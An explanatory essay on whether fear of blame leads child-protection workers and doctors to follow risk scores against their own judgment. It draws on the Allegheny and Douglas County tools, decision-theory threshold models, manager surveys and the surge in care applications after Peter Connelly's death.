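# Defensive decision-making with risk tools in child protection and medicine

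## What are risk tools, and what makes a decision defensive?

A risk tool is a checklist or statistical model that turns facts about a person or family into a score or category of risk. Social workers use risk tools to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and doctors use them to help decide whom to test, treat or send home. The professional usually makes the final decision, and she answers for it if a child or patient later comes to harm. So she may weigh what is best for the family or patient against what she could defend afterwards. The evidence is mixed on how often professionals put protecting themselves first.

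Suppose a teacher calls a county child abuse hotline to say that a seven-year-old has worn the same dirty clothes to school three days in a row. The child has no injuries and seems cheerful. The hotline worker can screen the report in (send it for investigation) or screen it out (close it without investigation). Based on the call alone, she would screen it out. Then the county's software returns a risk score of 19 out of 20, because the mother has been in jail and the family has several earlier reports.

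The case is invented, but agencies plan for cases like it. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes how a suburban county near Denver introduced such a score. Trainers told staff that the score reflected the family's history, not the current allegation. The planners expected some investigators to wonder why they had to visit a family over an allegation that looked innocuous. They also heard the concern that a team shown a high score at the outset would screen in the report without further thought. The county decided to reveal the score only after the team had made its own decision.

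### Checklists and record-based models

The most common tools in American child protection are checklists that a worker completes by hand. The best known is Structured Decision Making (SDM), a set of assessments from the non-profit Evident Change. About two thirds of US states use some version of it, according to a 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which handles child protection in and around Pittsburgh. Researchers build this type of checklist by sampling thousands of past cases and testing hundreds of possible risk factors, according to the Nebraska Supreme Court's *Bench Card* for judges. The checklist is an actuarial tool because its items and weights come from statistics on past cases, even though a person completes it.

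Evident Change's *SDM Combined Assessments Procedure Manual* (2026), written for Arkansas, explains how to score a family's risk. During an investigation the worker answers 16 questions, and each answer adds points to a neglect index, an abuse index or both. For example, a family would score 5 on the neglect index if it had a new report of neglect (1 point), a previous investigation (1) that was also for neglect (1), a baby under two (1) and a mother whose past drinking disrupted family life (1). A score of 5 to 8 counts as high risk. For a high-risk family the form recommends a referral to services even if the worker has found no immediate danger. The worker may raise the risk level by one step if she thinks the score is too low, but she may not lower it. She can take a different action from the recommended one if she explains why.

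The newer type of tool computes its score from records that agencies already hold. Allegheny County has used one, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, at its hotline since August 2016. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* how they built the second version. They took 45,801 records of children whose cases the county had investigated and attached 451 variables to each, including earlier reports, time in jail, juvenile probation, mental health services and details from birth certificates. They fitted a regression to 70% of the records and kept the other 30% for testing. This form of regression sets the weights of unhelpful variables to zero, which left 126 variables. They then ranked the predicted probabilities and divided them into twenty equal bands, so a score of 20 puts a child in the 5% with the highest predicted risk. When a report names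 several children, the highest score applies to all of them.

A score of 20 is therefore a rank, not a probability. In the test data, about 55% of the reports in which a child scored 20 led to foster care within two years. The model's area under the curve, a measure of overall accuracy, was 76%. This means that, given one child who later entered foster care and one who did not, the model ranks the child who entered care higher about 76 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

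Most agencies still rely on manual tools, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief from the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF). In the brief, ACF encourages states to move to record-based models, and it has also offered them $6 million to pilot these models. FREOPP, a think tank that favours the change, lists Los Angeles County, several Colorado counties and all of Idaho among the places already using a record-based model.

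Medicine uses both types. An emergency doctor may add up points for a patient with chest pain, while a hospital's computer may use electronic records to estimate which patients will return within a month.

### What a score predicts

According to the technical reports, the model predicts whether a court will order a child's removal from home within two years. A score of 19 is easy to misread as a 19-out-of-20 danger of abuse. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, encourages something close to that reading by describing the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

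A child is removed when a caseworker becomes worried enough to seek removal and a judge agrees. Some children suffer harm that no agency discovers, and they appear in the data as children for whom nothing happened. Others may enter foster care when they could safely have stayed at home, and they appear as correct predictions. A worker who disagrees with a high score is therefore disagreeing with a forecast of what her colleagues and the courts will do, and that forecast may not reflect the danger to the child.

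The developers chose to predict removal because the alternatives were worse. According to the methodology report from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019), a direct model of harm would need records of children whom the agency had left alone after the first report, which don't exist because the county investigates about half of all reports. Deaths and near-deaths are too rare to train a model on. For the less severe category of report that makes up most of the hotline's work, an official finding of maltreatment was not defined in a very meaningful way. The first version of the tool also predicted whether a family would be reported again, but the developers later dropped that outcome, partly because a bitter custody dispute can lead to many calls. SDM has a similar limitation, because Arkansas workers use it to estimate the chance that someone will report the family again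 within 12 to 18 months.

Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge "valid concerns" about predicting the system's response instead of harm, and they tested the second version against hospital records. Children with a high-risk report had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital visit for injury, and 1.46 times the odds of a visit for an abusive injury. They also looked at cancer, which a maltreatment score should not predict. The ratio for cancer was 1.23, and the margin of error included no effect. They concluded that the tool picks out children at risk of abuse-related injuries only. That seems too strong, because among children who were not Black, the ratio for cancer was 1.68, slightly above the 1.60 for abusive injury. Higher scores do go with more injuries, but the hospital data are only weak evidence that the scores single out abuse.

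### Base rates and the two kinds of error

A false positive is a person treated as dangerous, endangered or ill who is not. A false negative is a person treated as safe or well who then comes to harm or causes it. Every cut-off on a risk score produces some of both errors, and moving the cut-off to reduce one increases the other. The number of each depends on the tool's accuracy and on the base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the whole group.

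The first version of the Allegheny tool flagged the riskiest 24% of children for investigation. Of those flagged, 22.3% entered foster care within two years, compared with 9.7% of all the children. For 1,000 children named in reports, the percentages from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services give roughly these numbers:

| | Entered foster care within two years | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
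| Flagged as high risk | 54 | 186 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 43 | 717 | 760 |
| Total | 97 | 903 | 1,000 |

The flag was informative, since flagged children were about four times as likely to enter care as unflagged ones. But 186 of the flagged children, more than three quarters, did not enter care, and 43 of the 97 children who did had not been flagged. Judged by placement, the 186 are false positives and the 43 are false negatives, although some of the 186 may have suffered harm that no court acted on.

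The share of flagged children who go on to have the outcome depends on the base rate. It equals the share of children with the outcome whom the flag catches, times the base rate, divided by the share of all children flagged. With the table's figures, that is 0.55 × 0.097 ÷ 0.24, or about 22%. In tests, the second version flagged almost the same share and caught almost the same share of placements, but about 48% of the flagged reports ended in placement. The main reason is that placement was about twice as common in the group tested, with an implied base rate of about 21%. That group contained only reports that the county had investigated, and a report counted as a placement if any child named in it entered care.

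Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment, the outcomes that make headlines, appear in about 0.1% of the children's records in the county's data, and the flagged group included 49% of those records. By the same formula, about two in every thousand flagged records involve such an event, and in some of them it had already happened when the report came in. Severe abuse is also hard to model because it is rare. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 50 publications on child welfare, points out that severe cases are statistical outliers, on which ordinary regression models tend to do badly.

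So the hotline worker who doubts the 19 may well be right about this family, even if the tool beats her on average.

### When a decision is defensive

A defensive decision is one that the professional thinks is worse for the person assessed but safer for herself or her organisation. The hotline worker acts defensively if she still believes that a visit will do the family more harm than good, but orders it because a closed report with a score of 19 would look terrible later. If she orders the visit because the family's history has changed her mind, she is not acting defensively, even if she is glad that the decision also protects her.

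Defensiveness can take the form of matching the tool, so that the worker can point to the score if things go wrong. It can also take the form of erring toward caution whatever the score, because a needless investigation seldom ends a career and a missed case might. (Doctors' defensive medicine has its own two forms, assurance behaviour and avoidance behaviour: extra tests and treatment, and refusing risky patients or procedures.)

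When the score is high, a worker who wants the tool's cover and one who wants to be careful will both screen the report in. With a low score, matching and caution lead to different decisions. Suppose the dirty-clothes call had scored a 2. Matching the tool would then mean closing the report, while caution would mean investigating, against both the score and the worker's own judgment. If a call scores a 2 but truly alarms the worker, only matching could lead her to a defensive decision, because caution and her own judgment both favor investigating. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish the two forms by studying only high scores.

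The same behaviour can have other causes. Automation bias, in the strict sense, means following a machine's output because one fails to notice or weigh contrary evidence, without any motive of self-protection. Writers often use the term more loosely. In *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019), a post on the British government's Supporting Families blog, Thea Snow of the innovation foundation Nesta describes an imaginary London social worker, Molly. A caller reports a child with three weeks of bruising, the tool gives a low rating, and Molly takes no further action "despite her misgivings". Snow classes this as automation bias. But Molly has noticed the contrary evidence and it troubles her, so her decision does not fit the strict sense and might be defensive. In another of Snow's examples, Molly sends a low-rated report for assessment because that morning she heard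 of a child who died after similar complaints. Snow attributes this to a vivid memory distorting Molly's judgment, but fear of being the next worker in the news would lead to the same decision.

Molly could also have good reasons to follow the score. When Vaithianathan and colleagues scored old reports in Douglas County, they found that staff had screened in 46% of the children with the lowest score, of whom 0.3% entered care within two years. Staff had screened out over 40% of those with the highest score, and 27% of that group came back in a new report and entered care. The record-based models also seem to predict better than the checklists. In a California comparison cited by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 74.9% of the children whom a record-based model placed in the top 7% entered foster care, against 50.3% of an equally large group that SDM rated very high risk. These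 figures come from people who build or run such models, and they measure success by the outcome the models are built to predict, which favors the models somewhat. Still, a worker who knows such figures may reasonably trust the score over her first impression. She then believes that following it is better for the child, so her decision is not defensive.

Workers sometimes agree with a risk tool only to save effort. In interviews cited in the county's summary, some Allegheny screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool, and some were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. These are different problems, but one procedure can cause both. To raise a family's risk level, an Arkansas worker has to write down specific reasons and get her supervisor's signature. A tired worker may avoid this because it is extra work, and a frightened one because it leaves a document with her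 name on it.

A high rate of agreement with a tool is therefore poor evidence of defensiveness. Changing one condition while keeping the scores the same would give better evidence. If workers depart from the tool more often once nobody reviews their departures, fear of scrutiny probably kept some of them from departing before. A shorter form would mainly change the decisions of workers who followed the tool to save effort, and proof that the tool is inaccurate would mainly change the decisions of those who trusted it.

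The override penalty is the extra blame, scrutiny or work that a professional expects if she departs from the tool. Depending on how reviews are designed, this penalty can differ for high and low scores. Douglas County planned for managers to review high-scoring reports in real time whenever a team recommended screening them out. Low-scoring reports that a team had screened in for investigation would be reviewed periodically, after the fact. A worker there who dreads review therefore has a clear reason to go along with a score of 19, but much less reason to go along with a score of 2.

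## Why would fear of blame lead a professional to follow a tool she disagrees with?

A hotline worker who believes that a family is fine may still send an investigator if missing a child in danger would be far worse for her than investigating a family needlessly. A standard formula from decision theory makes this precise.

Call the cost of a false positive, here a needless visit, C_fp, and the cost of a false negative, here a missed harm, C_fn. Let p be the chance of harm as she judges it after weighing everything she knows, including the tool's score. Closing the report has an expected cost of p × C_fn. A visit has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, on the simplifying assumption that visits always prevent the harm. The visit is the cheaper choice when p × C_fn exceeds (1 − p) × C_fp, which is the same as saying that

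p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

The right-hand side is her threshold for intervening. It falls when missed harms become more costly and rises when needless visits do.

### A worked example

Suppose that society loses 1 unit from a needless visit and 9 from a missed harm. The risk threshold for a visit is then 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The worker puts the risk at 3% for one reported family and 6% for another. If she counts only society's losses, she should visit neither. Visits to 100 families like the riskier one would prevent 6 harms, and so a loss of 54 units, but the other 94 visits would be needless, a loss of 94 units.

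She also fears blame. If she closes a report and the child comes to harm, she faces an inquiry and might lose her job. That prospect matters as much to her as 10 units of harm to society, so her threshold drops to 1 ÷ (1 + 9 + 10), or 5%. Even without a tool, she now makes a defensive decision by visiting the 6% family, although she thinks the visit will do more harm than good.

The agency then gives her a tool that rates families as high or low risk. To isolate the effect of blame, suppose her estimates of 3% and 6% already take the rating into account. If she closes a report on a family rated high and a tragedy follows, she expects 30 units of blame on top of the usual 10. This override penalty lowers her threshold to 1 ÷ (1 + 9 + 40), or 2%. If the family was rated low, she can point to the rating afterwards, so she expects only 2 units of blame in total and her threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9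 + 2), or about 8.3%.

| What she takes into account | Her cost for a missed harm | Threshold | Family at 3% | Family at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs to society only | 9 | 10% | No visit | No visit |
| Ordinary blame, no tool | 19 | 5% | No visit | Visit |
| Blame after a high rating | 49 | 2% | Visit | Visit |
| Blame after a low rating | 11 | 8.3% | No visit | No visit |

The same fear can make a tool's user more cautious or less. After a high rating, she visits the 3% family, which she would have left alone if she had no tool. After a low rating, she leaves the 6% family alone. That is the better choice given the costs to society, but she would not have dared to make it without the rating to protect her from blame. Whether she orders more visits overall depends on how many highly rated families she places between 2% and 5%, and how many low-rated ones between 5% and 8.3%. An agency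 that adopts a tool could therefore carry out the same number of investigations as before but shift many of them from one group of families to another.

Cover from a low rating can also lead her to order too few visits. Suppose her manager criticises her for wasting an investigator's time whenever she orders a visit against a low rating and the visit finds nothing. If she gives that criticism a weight of 1 unit, the total weight of a needless visit rises to 2, and her threshold for visiting after a low rating rises to 2 ÷ (2 + 11), or about 15%. She would then defensively close the report on a family at 12%, which could leave a child in danger, even though a visit is justified when only the harms to society are counted.

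### The McLaughlin and Spiess model

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) includes the override penalty in a general model. "Recommendation-dependent preferences" means that a recommendation can change what a decision-maker wants as well as what she believes.

In the model, a designer builds a tool that recommends either a "safe" or a "risky" action. For a judge the safe action is to jail the defendant, and for a hotline worker it would be to investigate. The decision-maker sees the recommendation and also has information that the tool lacks, such as how a defendant answers questions in court. She and the designer agree on how bad each kind of mistake is. She understands what the recommendation implies about the risk, and she picks the action with the lowest expected loss to herself.

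Up to this point the tool can only help, because she can always ignore it. McLaughlin and Spiess then add one assumption: she suffers an extra loss if she goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. Call the extra loss D_high when the tool recommended investigating and she closed the report, and D_low when the tool recommended closing and she investigated. Her threshold after a recommendation to investigate becomes C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn + D_high). After a recommendation to close, it becomes (C_fp + D_low) / (C_fp + C_fn + D_low). Each extra loss moves the threshold towards the tool's advice, whatever she believes about the family. (The relief that a low rating brings in the worked example goes slightly beyond these formulas, which contain no ordinary blame for the tool to reduce.)

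As the extra losses grow, she agrees with the tool more often, until in the limit she departs from it only when she is certain. The people she decides about do worse on average, because she stops acting on what she alone knows. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings this does so much harm that any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none. The distortion is greatest in uncertain cases. A worker who is sure that a child is in no danger expects no tragedy, so she does not fear a penalty.

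The second result depends heavily on the assumption that she and the designer agree about how bad each kind of mistake is. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that if the two disagree, a penalty for overriding the tool may improve her decisions by moving them closer to the designer's priorities. An agency might want such a penalty if its staff close too many reports about a certain kind of family. Whether the penalty does harm therefore depends on whether she or the designer is the better judge of how bad each mistake is.

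They also consider a penalty for every departure from the tool, whether or not anything goes wrong. Paperwork is one such penalty, as in the Arkansas procedure for raising a family's risk level. In the worked example, suppose that a worker with ordinary blame of 10 must fill in a form each time she closes a report against the tool's advice, and that the form bothers her half as much as a needless visit. Her threshold falls from 5% to 2.5%. Blame after a tragedy would have to rise by 20 units to have the same effect, because the form is certain and the tragedy is unlikely. If the form bothered her as much as a needless visit, she would never override a high rating, even for a family that she knew to be safe.

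McLaughlin and Spiess offer two reasons why a professional might suffer an extra loss when she goes against the tool and is wrong. One is institutional. A bad outcome can lead to an audit or a lawsuit, and a doctor whose patient comes to harm has to show that she kept to accepted practice, which is easier if she did what the tool recommended. The people who judge her afterwards also know the outcome, which may affect how they view her reasoning even when they try to ignore it.

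The other motive is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If she treats the tool's advice as her reference point, any harm she could have avoided by following it feels like a loss, while any harm she avoids by departing from it feels like a gain. If losses weigh twice as much with her as gains, then with costs of 1 and 9 and no outside blame, her threshold is about 5.3% when the tool recommends investigating and about 18% when it recommends closing. So she could lean towards the tool even if nobody would ever learn what she had decided, when the only thing she could be protecting herself from is her own regret.

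The model predicts the effects of a penalty for overriding the tool but does not establish how large real penalties are. McLaughlin and Spiess cite studies whose results fit the idea, though most were not designed to isolate it.

### Why missed harms are easier to see

The example gave the worker 10 units of blame for a missed harm and, at first, none for a needless visit. McLaughlin and Spiess give reasons to expect such a gap. An insurer may query a doctor's unnecessary test, but the test is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. A judge who jails a harmless defendant may face no scrutiny, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. A manager who turns down a good applicant never has to explain that person's performance.

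A decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Researchers who study such decisions face the same obstacle and call it the selective labels problem. In child protection, if a worker closes a report and the child dies, there is an identifiable victim and the file shows who closed the report. If an investigator visits and no harm follows, the visit may have prevented harm, or there may have been none to prevent. Among 100 visited families at 3% risk, about 97 visits would be needless, but nobody could say which ones. The worker who ordered them could reasonably remember each one as a success. The families know what the visits put them through, but they can seldom prove that no harm would have occurred without a visit.

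Professional tennis offers a rare chance to watch how people respond to unequal blame, because cameras show whether each line call was right. In 2006, tournaments began letting players challenge calls. Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed, could then overturn a call in front of the crowd. Reversing a wrong "in" call during a rally settles the point, but a wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued. The umpire must then decide whether to replay the point or award it, which can start another argument.

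Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 men's tennis matches from before the challenge system with 589 from after it. When officials were under review, their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line (wrongly called "in") and fell by 4.1 points for balls up to 20 mm inside it (wrongly called "out"). Their overall accuracy within 100 mm of the line did not clearly change. In terms of the formula, they seem to have moved their threshold away from the more awkward mistake, which was wrongly calling a ball "out".

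The officials made this shift without seeing Hawk-Eye's view before they called, so they cannot have been copying its judgment of that ball. Sharper eyesight would not explain the shift either, since it would have reduced both kinds of error. The size of the shift is somewhat uncertain. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and when Almog and colleagues compared only events they could observe both with and without it, the shift remained sizeable but was estimated less precisely. A line judge's work is also very different from a social worker's. Still, the officials were professionals deciding in public, and for the first couple of years their formal evaluations did not use Hawk-Eye's data, so the prospect of an embarrassing reversal may have been enough to change their calls.

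### How often people admit to defensive decisions

The best source of evidence from ordinary offices is *C. Y. A.* (short for "cover your ass"), a survey of managers by Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018). They studied a large German public administration with about 20,000 managers at six levels. Section heads received an invitation and passed it down the hierarchy, and 950 managers took part. The researchers defined defensive decisions relative to what is best for the organisation, not for a client, and asked each manager how many of her ten most important decisions in the past year "had a defensive component".

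The managers reported an average of 2.5 defensive decisions out of ten. Eighty percent reported at least one, and 17% said that at least half of their ten were defensive. Managers reported fewer when their team treated errors as something to learn from instead of looking for someone to blame. The correlation was moderate (−0.31) and does not show which way the influence runs, since a manager who often decides defensively might come to see her colleagues as quick to blame.

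Artinger and colleagues regard their figures as conservative, because people tend to under-report defensive decisions and because bosses who feared the results may not have passed on the survey invitation. That is plausible, but the question could also have led managers to count too many decisions. A manager might have made the same decision without its "defensive component". When asked for an example, 386 managers gave one, but the researchers judged that only 298 of the examples concerned defensive decisions. Some of those 298 also fit the idea only loosely. One manager had kept a poor IT contractor because nobody made the effort to find another, which sounds more like inertia than fear.

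The examples also suggest that fear of a formal inquiry explains only a small share of defensive decisions. In 35% of them, managers were avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and in 19% they were giving in to pressure from superiors. Few mentioned legal consequences. A hotline worker may likewise worry more about a tense conversation with her supervisor tomorrow than about an inquiry that will probably never happen.

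A later experiment gives firmer evidence on cause. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) presented 315 managers at a large organisation with imagined situations. The managers chose defensively more often when the leader lacked authenticity and psychological safety was low, meaning that people expected punishment or embarrassment for admitting mistakes. An authentic leader made up for the lack of psychological safety. However, the scenarios were hypothetical, and neither study involved a risk tool. Together, the studies make it believable that many professionals sometimes put their own safety first, but they don't estimate how often a score is the reason.

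### Telling self-protection from learning

When a worker orders a visit after seeing a score of 19, an observer cannot tell from her decision alone whether she feared the penalty for overriding the tool or now thinks the risk is higher.

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, distinguished between a tool changing how risky people think a case is and changing how much risk they will accept. They recruited 2,140 members of the public online to act as officials deciding whether to release or detain criminal defendants, or whether to approve or reject home improvement loans. Some participants saw a tool's risk prediction and others did not. In each group, some estimated the risk of each case and others made the decision. Green and Chen split the tasks because asking a person to estimate risk might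 make her dwell on it. They could then compare decisions with and without the tool at the same level of perceived risk.

Those decisions differed, so the tool did more than inform people. In the loan task, participants who saw the tool rejected more applicants at every level of perceived risk, which reduced lending by an estimated 8.3%. In the bail task, the tool made participants respond more strongly to increases in perceived risk. Yet these participants had no job to lose and no inquiry to fear. The likely explanation is that a risk figure makes risk more salient and draws attention away from other considerations, such as a defendant's liberty. The method is limited because Green and Chen had to use one group's average estimates as a proxy for another group's beliefs. Still, the result means that a lower threshold alone does not prove self-protection.

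A stronger test changes the default without changing the information workers see. If a worker has seen the scores for years, and the agency then sends every family above 16 to investigation by default, a sudden jump in investigations at that score cannot come from learning about the families. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found such a shift among Kentucky bail judges. But fear of overriding the default is only one possible cause. The worker may also want to avoid the override form, or accept that her employer is entitled to set the threshold.

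Fear of blame is hard to distinguish from other motives, as decisions by immigration officers in the United States show. In June 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its risk tool so that it no longer recommended release in any case. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) reports that releases then fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Before the change, officers had overridden the tool well over half the time when it recommended release, but almost never when it recommended detention. Officers who feared blame for releases but not for detentions would be expected to act this way, but so would officers who favoured detention anyway or understood that their agency did. ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time, and Hausman could not separate the effect of the scores from that of the recommendations. Supervisors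 also became more likely to reverse an officer's decision to release after the change, so officers who departed from the tool had good reason to expect trouble.

Scrutiny can also change while the tool stays the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, and soon afterwards they went back to normal. The tool cannot have become more informative for those few weeks, and the extra detentions made little difference to how many defendants missed court or committed new offences. This is good evidence that exposure to blame changes decisions, but weaker evidence that the tool matters, because a judge worried about voters might detain more high-risk defendants even without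 a recommendation.

Comparing new staff with experienced staff is of limited use for separating fear of blame from learning. Beginners may follow the score more closely because they know less and so learn more from it, but McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts that a penalty for overriding the tool also has more effect on people with less information of their own.

An agency could test this more directly by asking workers to estimate the risk before and after they see the score. If a worker's estimate stays at 3% but her decision changes, she has not learned anything about the family. Being asked might change her behaviour, as Green and Chen feared, so the agency would have to ask only some of its staff.

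A sharper test would be for the agency to promise that no later inquiry will learn the score, while workers still see it and fill in the same forms. Workers who have learned from the score, are loss-averse, or merely find the number vivid should behave as before, but a worker who uses the score to protect herself from blame should change her decisions. In the worked example, her expected blame returns to 10 whatever the rating, and her threshold returns to 5%. She would stop visiting the 3% family with the high rating and start visiting the 6% family with the low one. Fewer visits to families with high ratings, together with more visits to those with low ratings, would be hard to explain except by fear of being blamed for going against the tool.

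Legal immunity should have a different effect. If nobody can sue over a missed harm, as active-duty patients in American military hospitals long could not, professionals face less blame in every case. Those who had been intervening to protect themselves should do so less often after both high and low ratings, although employers and newspapers could still blame them.

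## Does fear of blame make child protection more cautious?

Social workers remove more children from their families after a child's death becomes a scandal. English councils did so after the death of Peter Connelly made the news in 2008, and American agencies have done so after dozens of publicised deaths. It is less clear that the extra removals were defensive. A social worker may remove a child she would have left at home a year earlier, either because she fears for her job or because the scandal has convinced her that she was leaving children in danger. This evidence doesn't depend on risk scores, so it gives a baseline for judging what a tool adds.

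### The death of Peter Connelly

Peter Connelly, called "Baby P" in the first newspaper reports, died in the London borough of Haringey in August 2007. He was 17 months old and had suffered sustained abuse while on the council's register of children at risk, according to The Independent's *'Baby P effect' causes sharp rise in care applications*. The national media first reported the case on 11 November 2008, after his mother and two men had been convicted of causing or allowing his death.

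Newspapers and politicians blamed Haringey's social workers as well as the family. The children's secretary, Ed Balls, removed Sharon Shoesmith, the borough's director of children's services, and the council then dismissed her. In 2011 the Court of Appeal ruled that she had not had a fair hearing. The government also ordered a national review of child protection. Macleod, Hart and colleagues (2010) surveyed 37 directors of children's services and interviewed staff in six councils for *The Impact of the Baby Peter Case on Applications for Care Orders*. Staff far from Haringey felt the coverage was about them too, and one senior manager complained of the "public trashing of social workers from within government".

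Councils were soon taking more families to court. A care application asks a family court to give the council parental responsibility for a child who is suffering, or likely to suffer, significant harm. The Independent's *Sharp rise in care applications after death of Baby P* reported that councils made 367 applications in June 2008, 592 in November, 716 in December and 739 the following March, the highest monthly total since 2001. CYP Now's *Care proceeding applications soar after Baby P case* reported that the December figure was 294 higher than a year earlier.

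The annual totals come from *Three weeks in November... three years on* (Guy, Blessington and Green, 2012), a study for Cafcass, the public body that represents children in these cases.

| Year, April to March | Applications in England | Per 10,000 children, England | Per 10,000 children, Haringey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | 6,323 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| 2008–09 | 6,488 | 5.9 | 14.9 |
| 2009–10 | 8,832 | 8.0 | 20.2 |
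| 2010–11 | 9,204 | 8.3 | 22.6 |
| 2011–12 | 10,218 | 9.2 | 17.1 |

The national total of applications hardly changed in 2008–09 because a slump in the spring offset the surge in the winter. In April 2008 the courts brought in a new procedure, the Public Law Outline, which required councils to do more work before they applied. The government also began to charge councils for proceedings, and one council's lawyer put the fees at £4,825 for a case that went to a final hearing. Applications fell by 26% in one quarter. London boroughs, which had piloted the procedure a year earlier, had no slump. If they paid the new fees too, the unfamiliar paperwork probably mattered more than the money. A modest but certain burden had made councils slower to intervene, much as having to fill in a form can make a worker slower to override a tool.

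Councils were therefore partly catching up during the winter surge, and applications had begun to recover in the summer, before the publicity. But catching up cannot explain most of the rise, because a 26% drop from an average quarter of 2007–08 is only about 400 applications, and councils made 2,509 more applications in 2009–10 than in 2007–08.

Councils were also receiving reports about more children. In one council that Macleod and colleagues visited, reports from the public and other professionals rose from about 130 a month to 160. In another, more than half of the new reports were too minor to justify even a first assessment. Professionals in other agencies seemed keen to pass responsibility on, and one said at a meeting about a child, "all I'm trying to do is prevent another Baby P situation". However, a new report usually takes time to become a court case, so Macleod and colleagues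 think many of the first extra applications probably concerned families whom social workers already knew.

### Overdue action or self-protection?

To find out whether the extra applications were justified, Cafcass surveyed children's guardians, who are experienced social workers who represent the child in court and scrutinise the council's plans. For applications from three weeks in November 2008, the guardians thought that 53.7% had come at the right time, 43.9% too late and only 2.4% too early. Guy and colleagues repeated the survey for November 2011, when 203 guardians answered questions about 247 cases. They judged 67.1% well timed, 28.8% late and 4.1% early, and in 85.4% of cases they saw no alternative to going to court. Cafcass described the rise in applications as mainly "corrective action" in cases that had already passed the legal threshold.

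The children's histories support this explanation of the first surge. In the 2008 sample, 36.1% of the children had been in continuous contact with children's services for more than five years, compared with 9.1% in 2011. Councils seem to have gone back to families on whose cases they had delayed decisive action. But by 2011 many of those old cases had gone through the courts, nearly a fifth of the children were new to the council, and applications were still rising. A backlog cannot explain this later increase, but better recognition of neglect or a lasting fear of criticism might. Of the 121 guardians who offered reasons for the continuing rise, 58 mentioned Peter Connelly.

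Guardians were also imperfect judges of whether councils had become too cautious. They had seen the same news coverage as everyone else, and a guardian who called an application premature might share the blame if the child went home and died. They also saw only the families whom councils took to court. The first survey had a response rate of 20.4%, compared with 82% for the second, so its results are less reliable.

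If councils were bringing more weak cases to court, judges should have been approving a smaller share of applications. But 25 of the 37 directors surveyed by Macleod and colleagues thought the share had stayed the same. This is some evidence against a large increase in unfounded cases, provided that judges had not become more cautious too.

The effect is also hard to date. Applications fell in 2013–14 after years of increases, according to the law firm Farleys, and the head of Cafcass said that councils had by then protected a group of children who had been at risk. Investigations tripled from 65,000 in 2003 to around 200,000 a year, according to Community Care's *The tragic deaths of Arthur and Star*, an opinion piece prompted by the killings of two more young children. The writer attributes the growth to defensive practice after each tragedy. But investigations rose year after year, and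 a steady rise is much harder to attribute to particular scandals than the jump in applications in the winter of 2008.

### Munro on blame and procedure

Eileen Munro, a professor of social policy at the London School of Economics, gave the best-known account of how blame affects child protection work. The government asked her to review child protection in England in 2010. In her final report, published in 2011, she argued that successive reforms, each reasonable on its own, had together created a system that focused too much on procedure.

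She argues, roughly, that when a child dies, the members of an inquiry, who already know the outcome, find a step that somebody missed and recommend a new rule. Managers and inspectors then check whether staff follow the rule, because checking a form is easier than finding out whether a child is better off. A social worker can defend herself if she followed every rule, even if she did the child no good, but not if she broke a rule to help a child and things went wrong. After this has happened several times, staff spend so much time on compliance that they have little left for getting to know families, which is how they would notice danger.

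In child protection, departing from the rulebook brings extra blame if the outcome is bad, as departing from a recommendation does in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. A service manager interviewed by Macleod and colleagues said, for example, that after a child's death staff concentrate on making sure that they have done their statutory visits and risk assessments. But the manager included seeing each child alone among these tasks, and that may be the only way to learn that a parent is violent, so some rules protect both the worker and the child.

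Munro's argument also predicts that fear of blame will produce conformity more than caution. A worker who wants to show that she followed procedure will intervene more if the rules encourage it and less if they don't. After the Public Law Outline called for councils to prepare more thoroughly before going to court, fewer children came before a judge for a few months.

Munro's later paper, *Predictive analytics in child protection* (2019), applies the argument to computed scores. She acknowledges that social workers also face severe criticism, though less often, when people think they have removed a child without good grounds. She expects workers in a punitive culture to follow a tool because "there is a safety in blaming the tool" if a case ends badly. Munro calls this automation bias, although workers who follow a score against their own judgment to protect themselves from blame are deciding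 defensively. Munro presents this as a danger to watch for and does not measure how often it happens.

### What social workers admit

Few social workers say they practise defensively. When interviewees brought up defensive practice with Macleod and colleagues, they always said it happened in another team, council or agency. The head of one council's legal team said their borough had not changed the level of risk it would accept, but that other boroughs had. Interviewees cannot all have been right about both their own workplaces and other people's. Some warned that after so much criticism, staff found it very hard to discuss their own practice openly.

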